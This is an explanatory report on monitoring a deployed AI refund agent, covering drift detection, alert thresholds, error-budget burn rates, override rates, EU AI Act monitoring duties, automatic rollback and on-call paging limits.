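Many organisations may not monitor their AI at all. In a 2025 Pacific.ai survey cited in TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business*, only 48% of organisations reported monitoring their production systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. That figure covers all AI, not just agents, and the article doesn't describe the sample.

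### Why drift and outcomes are hard to measure

For their report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They report over 250 participants in total, although the attendance figures for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. They sorted their findings into six kinds of monitoring. The examples in the last column apply these to the refund agent.

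| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Audited success rate |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and high quality? | Override rate; time reviewers spend on each case |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to trick the agent into paying |
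| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Refunds that breach consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Whether some groups are wrongly refused more often |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers' material. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected the subject. If so, the override rate is one of the least researched signals.

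Under functionality, the report lists the lack of established baselines and thresholds as a gap. Participants wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction, but the report doesn't propose any. One participant found it unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly.

Drift is hard to detect partly because operators usually have to start with the incoming data. If the refund shop starts selling in Spain, its requests will look different at once, but the agent may still handle them well. The shop needs verified outcomes to check this, and according to the report these are often late, expensive or unavailable. Some faults also appear only over a long period, so the operator has to store more data for longer.

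Customer feedback is a poor substitute. One participant warned that people tend to ignore automated surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy.

The report is useful as a list of problems but can't show how common each one is. Staff took notes instead of recording the workshops, and two reviewers then sorted the comments by theme. They did not count how many organisations faced each problem.

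The literature review by Naveed and colleagues counts sources rather than operators. Of its 94 sources, 15 report missing or late outcomes as a problem, and eight offer at least a partial remedy. Nine report difficulty telling real drift from ordinary variation, and 18 offer at least a partial remedy. The available tools therefore focus more on detecting change than on checking whether results are still correct.

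Only two sources include monitoring for concept drift, a change in the relationship between a request and its correct answer. Suppose the refund shop extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, but the agent keeps applying the old rule. Many of its refusals are now wrong, but a monitor that checks only inputs and outputs would find nothing unusual, because the requests and the agent's decisions look the same as before.

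### From defining a metric to responding

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages:

1. **Define:** choose the metric, baseline and threshold, such as an audited success rate of 92% with a daily limit of 87.9%.
2. **Observe:** collect the data, for example by saving a trace of each refund.
3. **Detect:** compare the data with the threshold.
4. **Notify:** send an alert or update a dashboard.
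5. **Analyse:** find the cause.
6. **Respond:** change the system.

Threshold configuration, data collection, automated alerts and dashboards are among the techniques that the sources cover most widely. They cover responses to alerts less widely, and the classification has only two techniques for responding: guardrails, which block or alter unacceptable outputs, and automated retraining. Rollback isn't among them, though Naveed and colleagues list it among the corrective actions that future work should match to particular causes.

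The sources often discuss thresholds, but 15 report trouble with them or with the quality of alerts, and 19 offer some help, such as limits that adapt to the data. Naveed and colleagues consider the basic trade-off between missed faults and false alarms unresolved. They also want tools that can tell urgent alerts from those that can wait. Few teams could buy a tool today that decides which refund problems are urgent enough to wake an engineer.

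Finding the cause of a problem is the most frequently reported difficulty, in 31 of the 94 sources, partly because monitors usually cover only some of the system. The review separates five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent's steps and tools, the servers, and the business that uses the results. No source covers all five, and only eight cover four. If the refund agent starts paying the wrong amounts, a monitor on the model alone can't show whether the order database changed its prices from dollars to cents.

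The sources also limit what the review can establish about everyday practice. They include 37 academic works and 57 non-academic ones, 39 of which are websites for monitoring tools. Of the 50 sources that cover generative AI, 33 are tool websites. The popularity of thresholds and dashboards may therefore partly reflect what vendors sell. The classification's 15 properties include no separate category for calibration, and human feedback, which would include overrides, receives little coverage as a source of data.

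### Fixed thresholds that vendors publish

Some vendors recommend specific thresholds. Fruxon's *What is AI Agent Monitoring?* (2026) recommends rolling back automatically if task completion falls below 70% over five minutes, and paging the on-call engineer if it falls below 80% over 15 minutes. DataRobot's *How to measure agent performance* sets a benchmark of at least 85% and calls for immediate attention below 80%. Beam AI's *5 AI Agent Production Metrics Your Monitoring Dashboard Is Missing* recommends an alert when weekly accuracy is more than three points below the 30-day average.

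Beam AI considers an override rate below 15% healthy, recommends an alert above 20% and advises retraining the escalation logic above 25%. TechTarget gives pausing a rollout at 30% as an example of a rule a company might write.

None of these sources gives data to support its thresholds. Beam AI mentions a bank whose agents maintain 95.7% accuracy, but that doesn't explain why an alert should go off at three points rather than two or five. The thresholds are advice, and an operator needs to test them against its own volume and baseline.

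Fruxon's rollback rule shows how much the volume matters. At 20,000 tasks a day, the refund agent handles about 69 in five minutes, so the rule requires 21 failures. If requests arrive evenly and the shop knows every outcome immediately, the rule works as follows:

| True success rate | Average wait for an automatic rollback |
|---|---|
| 92% | More than a century |
| 89% | About a year |
| 80% | About 3 hours |
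| 70% | About 10 minutes |

The rule is reasonable for a severe fault. For a fall to 80%, the 15-minute warning would also page an engineer within about half an hour on average. But a three-point fall could continue for months without triggering a rollback.

An agent that handles 500 tasks a day gets about two every five minutes. If one of the two fails, the success rate is 50%, well below the limit, and an agent with 92% success has a 15% chance of at least one failure in two tasks. If requests arrive at random, the rule would trigger roughly 30 rollbacks a day while nothing was wrong. The refund shop could have the same problem on a quiet night. With only seven requests every five minutes, three failures would trigger a rollback, which would happen by chance about once every six hours.

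The shop also can't know every outcome within five minutes, because its auditors check only one or two requests in that time. It would have to apply the rule to the agent's own reports or an automated grader's verdicts, both of which contain errors.

DataRobot's limit of 80% doesn't depend on a five-minute window, but it ignores the agent's starting rate. The refund agent could fall from 92% to 81%, with 2,200 more failures a day, and still be above the limit for immediate attention. DataRobot gives better advice elsewhere in the same article, recommending statistical process control and alert thresholds based on business impact.

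Beam AI's rule does take the agent's past performance into account, but Beam AI also suggests a weekly review of 50 decisions as the minimum for teams without a suitable platform. With that few decisions, an agent that averages 92% would fall more than three points below its average about one week in five by chance. The refund shop audits 2,800 requests a week, so it would almost never get such a false alarm.

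The moving average is a poor baseline for detecting a slow decline because it falls too. Beam AI describes an agent that launches at 95% accuracy and has fallen to 88% three months later. If the decline were steady, the weekly figure would stay only about one point below the 30-day average. The alert would probably never go off, even though Beam AI wants it to catch this kind of failure.

The override thresholds are hard to apply elsewhere because Beam AI counts only decisions that the agent escalated to a person. If staff at the refund shop reviewed only the agent's least confident decisions, the normal override rate of about 15% would already be at Beam AI's limit for a healthy agent. If they reviewed randomly chosen decisions, a doubled failure rate would raise the override rate to 12.5%, which would still count as healthy. The override rate would reach TechTarget's 30% only if the agent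 got almost half of the reviewed decisions wrong.

Neither source gives a lower limit for the override rate, so a team whose reviewers approved everything without reading it would pass both tests with a rate of zero.

### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

European law doesn't set a threshold either. The EU's AI Act places its main monitoring duties on high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or sort job applications. Article 72 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

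These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

The Act sets no minimum success rate, maximum override rate or limit on calibration error. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the provider to state the figure in the system's instructions. The Act's numerical requirements cover record-keeping and deadlines. For example, deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and providers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident.

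An ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the shop could choose its own thresholds. A bank that bought an agent to assess loan applications could compare the provider's stated accuracy with its own audits, but it would still have to decide how large a shortfall required action.

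## Operating rules for paging someone or waiting for the sprint review

Neither vendors nor regulators supply a usable threshold, so the refund shop has to write its own rules for responding to a breach. Site reliability engineering, the discipline Google developed for running its services, is a good starting point. Its rules use the failure rate to determine whether to page someone or open a ticket to be handled in working hours. The usual numbers suit services that almost never fail, so they need changing for an agent that gets 8% of requests wrong.

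### Error budgets and burn rates

An error budget is the number of failures a success target allows over a set period. A web service with 20,000 requests a day and a 99.9% target can fail 600 requests in 30 days. The burn rate is the observed failure rate divided by the rate the target allows. At a burn rate of 1, the service uses up its budget in 30 days, and at a burn rate of 2, it does so in 15.

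*Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, explains why simpler alerts work badly. An alert that goes off whenever failures reach 0.1% over ten minutes could do so 144 times a day while the service still met its target. An alert that waits for failures to last ten minutes would never go off if a service failed completely for five minutes in every ten, although each failure would use almost 12% of the month's error budget.

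Google instead recommends choosing how much of the budget a fault may use before somebody hears of it:

burn-rate threshold = share of budget × hours in the period ÷ hours in the window

| Response | Share of budget | Long window | Short window | Threshold for a 30-day period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4 |
| Page | 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 0.05 × 720 ÷ 6 = 6 |
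| Ticket | 10% | 24 hours | 2 hours | 0.10 × 720 ÷ 24 = 3 |
| Ticket | 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 0.10 × 720 ÷ 72 = 1 |

An alert fires only when the burn rate exceeds the threshold in both windows. The long window shows that the fault has used a meaningful share of the budget, and the short one shows that it is still happening. Without the short window, the one-hour alert could stay on for an hour after engineers had fixed the fault.

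The thresholds also depend on the length of the period. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, gets 13.44 instead of 14.4 for the same 2% in one hour because it uses a 28-day period.

### Why the usual thresholds fail for agents

Suppose the refund shop sets a target of 90% success over 30 days, two points below the agent's normal rate. The target allows 60,000 failures out of 600,000 requests. The agent normally has 48,000, so its burn rate is 0.8.

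The failure rate can't exceed 100%, so the highest possible burn rate is

maximum burn rate = 1 ÷ (1 − target)

The maximum burn rate is 1,000 for a 99.9% target but only 10 for a 90% target. With a 90% target, a page set to trigger at a burn rate of 14.4 would therefore never go off, even if the agent got every request wrong. Google points this out, and *Burn Rate Alerts* explains that Datadog's software rejects any threshold above the maximum.

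| Google's rule | Success rate that triggers it, 99.9% target | Success rate that triggers it, 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| 14.4 over 1 hour (page) | Below 98.6% | None |
| 6 over 6 hours (page) | Below 99.4% | Below 40% |
| 3 over 24 hours (ticket) | Below 99.7% | Below 70% |
| 1 over 3 days (ticket) | Below 99.9% | Below 90% |

If the agent's success rate fell to 80%, the burn rate would be only 2. The shop would get a ticket after about 12 hours but no page, and if each extra failure costs $50, it would lose $5,000 an hour. Datadog considers the usual thresholds reasonable for targets as low as 96%, but even at 96%, the one-hour page requires 58% of requests to fail.

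The underlying problem is the size of the budget. Two percent of the web service's budget is 12 failures, but 2% of the refund agent's is 1,200.

Honeycomb, another maker of monitoring software, took a different approach with an early language-model feature that turned plain-language questions into database queries. Majors and Carter date the feature's release to May 2023 in *Observability in the Age of AI*. Honeycomb set a target of 75% over seven days and later raised it to 80%. It sent a chat message when the budget was four hours from running out and advised strongly against paging anyone.

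This kind of alert works at any target, and a message was probably enough for a feature that Honeycomb did not consider mission-critical. For the refund shop, the alert would be far too slow. If success fell to 80% at the start of a 30-day period, the budget would run out after 15 days, and the alert would come four hours before that.

### A separate target for severe failures

One remedy is to give the worst failures their own strict target. The shop might define a severe failure as a refund that exceeds the price paid, goes to an account other than the customer's, or is issued without an identity check. With a 99.9% target for avoiding these, the maximum burn rate is 1,000 again and Google's thresholds work. The shop would page someone after more than 12 severe failures in an hour or more than 30 in six hours.

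Suppose a fault sends one refund in a hundred to the wrong account. The overall success rate falls by at most one percentage point, a drop that the CUSUM chart would take about 16 days to detect. But the fault produces about eight severe failures an hour, so the six-hour rule would page someone in under four hours.

This works only if a program can recognise severe failures in the payment records of all 20,000 requests. At the target rate, an audit of 400 requests would contain one severe failure every two or three days, far too few for an hourly rule. The definition of a severe failure therefore has to leave out serious mistakes that only a person would recognise, such as accepting a forged receipt.

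Bajaj also argues for separate budgets, because the acceptable failure rates for a credit-decision system and an internal search assistant can differ greatly even if both run on the same model. For customer-facing uses, including help with claims, Bajaj proposes a maximum of five weighted failures per 1,000 requests. The refund agent has 80 unweighted failures per 1,000, so whether it would meet that limit depends heavily on the weight given to minor failures.

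A team can end up with more separate targets than it can maintain. Google recommends sorting requests into about five classes and using the same alert settings for all of them. Two classes, severe failures and all failures, are probably enough for the refund shop. If even one failure of some kind would be unacceptable, the payment system should block that kind of failure, because an alert would come too late.

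### Thresholds fitted to a 90% target

The other remedy is to keep the overall target and change the thresholds. For low targets, Datadog recommends either a longer window or a smaller share of the budget. The shop could keep Google's 2% and use an eight-hour window, or use 0.5% and a two-hour window. Both give a threshold of 1.8 (0.02 × 720 ÷ 8 and 0.005 × 720 ÷ 2). Either rule triggers an alert when success over its window is below 82%, but after a fall to 80%, the two-hour rule takes about 1.7 hours to do so and the eight-hour rule takes about 6.7.

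The two-hour window needs more data than audits provide. It contains only about 33 audited requests, and six failures among them would trigger the rule, which would happen by chance about once every two days. The eight-hour window contains 133 audits and would give a false alarm only once in several years, but audit results arrive late for either window. The two-hour rule is therefore practical only if an automated grader checks every request and the results are corrected for the grader's errors.

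| Response | Long window | Short window | Threshold | Success rate that triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 4 | Below 60% |
| Page | 2 hours | 10 minutes | 1.8 | Below 82% |
| Ticket | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | Below 90% |

With verdicts on every request and even traffic, these rules would respond much faster to large faults:

| Success falls from 92% to | Google's thresholds | Fitted thresholds |
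|---|---|---|
| 0% | Page after 3.4 hours | Page after 13 minutes, automatic action after 21 |
| 80% | Ticket after 12 hours | Page after 1.7 hours |
| 89% | Ticket after 2 days | Ticket after 2 days |

In a total failure, the fitted rules would reduce the extra failures before the first page from 2,600 to about 170. A three-point fall still produces only a ticket. To page someone for that, the shop would need a threshold so close to normal performance that an ordinary change in the mix of requests could trigger a page.

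Artificial requests with known answers are another way to find out quickly whether the agent is working. Google recommends them for services with little traffic, and they would also help the refund shop on quiet nights. Suppose the shop sends the live agent 20 simple test claims an hour, and the agent normally gets 99% of them right. Four wrong answers in an hour would happen by chance about once in three years. Google warns that such requests cover only a few of the things users do, and that successful ones can hide real users' failures, so the shop should chart them separately from real claims.

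### Four questions about a breach

The right response to a breach depends on how fast it causes harm, whether the shop can undo the harm, whether a person can act on the alert now, and how certain the signal is. For an alert at night, the first two questions and the last combine into one estimate:

loss from waiting = chance that the alarm is real × extra failures per hour × hours until morning × cost of a failure the shop can't undo

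If success falls to 80% at 2 a.m. and the working day starts at 9, waiting costs 100 × 7 × $50 = $35,000. Even if half of such alarms were false, the expected loss from waiting would be $17,500, which would clearly justify a page.

This arithmetic alone would justify a page for almost anything, since a fall of only 0.2 points costs nearly $600 by morning, probably more than the direct cost of a night call. But an engineer can take only so many pages seriously, and a night page helps only if there is something useful to do before morning. Paging an engineer at 2 a.m. saves nothing if nobody can identify the cause until auditors have examined another hundred cases.

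The shop's arrangements partly determine whether the harm is reversible. If the shop already holds approved refunds for eight hours, an alert can extend the hold until staff arrive in the morning, though this doesn't help customers whose claims the agent wrongly refused. A hold also suits an uncertain signal, because a false alarm only delays some refunds by a few hours.

The following rules for the refund agent are based on those considerations. The limits for audits, overrides, calibration and rollback come from the agent's own baselines, so another operator would need different numbers.

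| Breach | Extra failures per hour | Can the shop undo them? | Can a person act now? | Certainty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Success, sudden:** over 12 severe failures in an hour | 12 or more | Rarely | Yes | High | Automatic payment hold; page |
| **Success, sudden:** below 60% for an hour | 270 or more | Partly | Yes | High | Automatic rollback after a recent release, otherwise reduced traffic; page |
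| **Success, sudden:** below 82% for two hours | 80 or more | Partly | Yes | Fairly high | Page |
| **Success, slow:** below 90% for three days, or a CUSUM alert | 8 to 25 | Partly | Seldom | Moderate | Next-day ticket |
| **Overrides, sudden rise:** 42 or more in 333 reviews | Up to 100 | Partly | Yes | Moderate | Page |
| **Overrides, sudden fall:** 123 or fewer in a day | About 1 | Partly | No | Low | Next-day ticket |
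| **Overrides, slow:** gradual change in either direction | A few at most | Partly | No | Low | Sprint review |
| **Calibration, sudden:** stated confidence jumps within an hour | 6 or 7 | Partly | Seldom | High for confidence, low for success | Pause any release; next-day ticket |
| **Calibration, slow:** weekly error above 0.064 | A few | Partly | No | Moderate | Sprint review |
| **Rollback, sudden:** a live rollback passes 18 minutes | Up to 767 | Partly | Yes | High | Payment hold; page a second engineer |
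| **Rollback, slow:** a drill takes over 18 minutes | None yet | Nothing to undo | In working hours | High | Next-day ticket; no releases until a drill passes |
| **Rollback, slow:** drills take longer but stay under 18 minutes | None yet | Nothing to undo | In working hours | Moderate | Sprint review |

### The disputed cases

A next-day ticket to the person who manages the reviewers is a better response to a sudden fall in overrides than a page. The fall may mean that nobody is checking the agent, but if staff approve 28% of cases unread, they let through only 27 more wrong decisions a day, or about eight between 2 a.m. and 9 a.m. Finding out whether careless review is the cause also takes a blind second review, which an engineer can't do alone at night.

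The exception is when there are no overrides at all. At the normal rate, the chance of seeing none in two hours, or 167 reviews, is less than one in a million. The most likely explanation is that the review software is approving cases by itself. The shop should hold those refunds automatically, or page someone if it can't.

A sudden jump in stated confidence does not need to page anyone, even if the shop sends staff the decisions with the lowest confidence. If a new model stated 99% for everything, that selection would be no better than random, and about 156 more failures would get past staff each day, assuming they catch 60% of the errors they see. Correcting the confidence takes days of audits, so the only quick remedy is to revert the release that caused the jump. The release software can pause or revert a gradual rollout without waking anyone.

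Slow changes in calibration can usually wait for the sprint review because they have little effect on which cases staff see. The exception is the unreviewed 99% band, where the shop should open a next-day ticket if the weekly success rate falls below 93.5%.

How soon a team needs to respond to a slow fall in success depends on task volume. A one-point fall costs the refund shop $10,000 a day, or $140,000 if left for two weeks. The same fall would cost an agent with 500 tasks a day only $250 a day, so its team could reasonably leave it for the sprint review. The refund shop's team uses the next-day ticket to find the cause. If the cause is a new kind of request that needs new tools and tests, the team can plan that work at the sprint review and send those requests to staff in the meantime.

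A slow rollback drill causes no immediate harm, so the team may put off dealing with it. If the team releases weekly and reviews its plans monthly, it could make four more releases without a dependable way to revert them. Stopping releases until a drill passes does less harm than one bad release, though the team should allow an exception for urgent fixes.

### Automatic rollback and reduced traffic

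An automatic response makes sense when a false alarm does little harm. Suppose the previous version of the agent gets 91% of requests right. Rolling back unnecessarily from a version that gets 92% right would cause about eight extra failures an hour, while rolling back from a faulty version that gets 60% right would prevent about 260. The automatic rule would therefore be worthwhile even if only about one alarm in thirty were real.

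Rolling back helps only when a release caused the fault, so it should be automatic for just a day or so after each release. At other times, the shop can send the affected requests to staff instead of the agent, though any beyond the 83 an hour they can handle will have to wait.

Fetch Rewards' *Eval Gate Operations* describes how one company, which runs a shopping-rewards app, handles regressions after a release. Its response depends on which minimum score the agent falls below:

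| Breach | Response |
|---|---|
| Safety or refusal floor | Automatic reduction of the affected component's traffic to 0%, and a page |
| Quality floor | Chat alert, a mark on the dashboard and an investigation within 24 hours, without a page |

Fetch Rewards prefers reducing traffic to rolling back because a reduction is easy to reverse if the automated grader was wrong. According to the guide, the automatic reduction depends on a component still under development, so an operator has to reduce traffic by hand until it is ready. The company records both kinds of breach in one file to look for trends.

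The guide's reason for not paging on quality is that "a quality regression does not justify a 3am response". This may be right for an assistant whose weaker answers mostly annoy people, but it would be wrong for the refund agent, because a fall to 80% is a quality regression that costs $5,000 an hour. The kind of floor is a reasonable proxy for how harmful and reversible a fault is, but not for how fast the harm accumulates. Reducing traffic to zero would also hurt the refund shop, because staff could not keep up with the queue.

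The shop can get the benefits of both methods by keeping the previous version running on a few servers. Google's *On-Call*, another chapter of the workbook, explains that redirecting requests away from faulty servers can take seconds, whereas a rollback may take minutes or longer. If the old version is ready to accept all the traffic, redirecting requests to it works as a fast rollback.

Automatic actions need limits. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes Google's rules for AI agents that repair its services. The system assesses the risk of each action given current conditions, such as other deployments, active incidents and the time of day. Diverting traffic from one location might be safe on a normal day but dangerous during a regional peak. Google also requires a way to preview an action and limits on how often agents can act. The same precautions suit a simple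 rollback program. The refund shop could allow one automatic rollback a day and require a person to approve a second, so that two faulty versions can't keep replacing each other.

*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing agents in large companies, puts an AI investigation between automatic recovery and paging someone. Google's similar system spends about two minutes collecting recent changes, related anomalies and similar past incidents, and attaches them to the alert before it reaches an engineer. If the refund shop's success rate fell to 80%, a two-minute delay would mean about three extra failures, but it might save the engineer much more than two minutes in finding the cause. In a total failure, the delay would mean about 26 extra failures, so the page should go out immediately and the details should follow.

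### Collecting and resetting the baseline

All these rules depend on knowing how each agent normally behaves. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on each agent, including its completion and escalation rates, choice of tools, number of reasoning steps and distribution of confidence scores.

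For the refund shop, the baseline success rate has a standard error of 0.36 points after two weeks of audits and 0.26 after four. The difference hardly affects the daily limit, but it matters for a CUSUM chart, which adds up small shortfalls. With an accurate baseline, a healthy agent would trigger a false alarm every two years. If the baseline is one standard error too high, false alarms come about every three months with two weeks of audits and every five months with four. Four weeks is therefore the better choice, and the shop should keep refining the baseline while the agent stays unchanged.

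AWS also recommends updating baselines every week for agents under active development and every month or longer for stable ones. Otherwise, it warns, legitimate changes will eventually make every day look abnormal. This is good advice for measures with no correct value, such as the number of tool calls per refund. But the success baseline should change only when somebody has approved the new level and recorded why, because otherwise it would follow a slow decline.

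*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes resetting thresholds at regular intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after events such as a model update, a change to safety filters or a large shift in the data. It also proposes that teams log and validate each reset. The paper does not test whether these proposals improve detection.

After a model update, the table that converts stated confidence into expected success needs resetting first, because it is unreliable from the first day. The shop can choose whether to reset the success baseline. If the new model gets 90% right, lowering the baseline to match would make a two-point regression look normal. If it gets 94% right, the shop should raise the daily limit from 87.9% to 90.4%, or the agent could lose about six points before triggering an alert.

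A team that changes its model every month may never have four stable weeks. It can instead release each version gradually and compare it with the old version on the same days.

A new grader needs the same care as a new agent. Fetch Rewards requires anyone who makes a major change to a grader to tick a checkbox confirming that they have recalculated the thresholds or scheduled the work. It relies on a checkbox because the size of an edit to the grader's instructions doesn't reliably predict how much the scores will change. The company also aims to restore an earlier grader within 15 minutes without touching the agent. The refund shop would need the same ability, since a faulty grader could otherwise trigger repeated rollbacks.

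### How many pages an engineer can handle

Sending every breach to the on-call engineer would make the table useless. Google's *Being On-Call* reports that an incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, fixing it and writing it up. Google therefore allows at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift and expects most shifts to have none. Two incidents fill the whole shift, so the limit is a poor target for normal operation.

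Great Circle (2018) reports that the typical load at Google is a single-digit number of pages a week, or slightly more. GitLab's *Measuring Success* sets a goal of no pages for its second tier of on-call engineers, and no more than one week on call per month. These figures come from companies' experience and policies, not from experiments that varied the number of pages and measured how many real faults engineers missed.

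Still, too many alerts probably make people careless. Google's workbook quotes a reader whose on-call engineer received about a hundred pages a day and ignored many of them. The testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts also rejected fewer dangerous commands late in a session, though they were approving actions rather than answering pages.

The refund shop's paging rules fit easily within Google's limit. The four-hour override rule would give a false alarm about once every ten weeks, and the rules based on payment records and graded requests would do so much less often under normal traffic. If the shop instead paged someone for every breach in 100 hourly series, the false alarms alone, about three a day, would use most of that limit.

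One fault can also trigger several rules. If success falls to 60%, the one-hour, two-hour and override rules may all go off. Google recommends grouping alerts so that each incident produces about one page. Sidhu and colleagues add that teams should be able to audit this grouping, and that it must never hide a severe alert or a new kind of anomaly. At the refund shop, a page about overrides should therefore not suppress a later page about severe failures, even if both seem to come from the same release.

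Google tests new alerts for about a week before they can page anyone, and during the test an alert might email its author instead. A week is enough to expose an alert that goes off every day, but one that gives a false alarm once a week on average has a 37% chance of staying silent for the whole test. The shop should also run each new rule on several months of old data. To check that a rule detects real faults, the shop can inject some, such as false replies from a tool, as *The CASE Framework* advises. It should do this in a copy of the system where no money moves.

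Response times matter as much as the number of pages. Google's teams typically have either 5 or 30 minutes to start work on a page. The refund shop's 18-minute rollback limit allows half an hour for the decision, which a 30-minute response time would use up. The shop therefore needs a five-minute response or an automatic rollback for its worst faults. A five-minute response is demanding because the engineer has to stay near a laptop and a network connection.

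Google calculates that a team at one site needs at least eight engineers to keep two people on call at all times if each is on call one week a month. Keeping one person on call takes four engineers on the same schedule. A team of three can't sustain that schedule, so it should rely more on payment holds and automatic rollback and page someone only for faults those measures don't stop.
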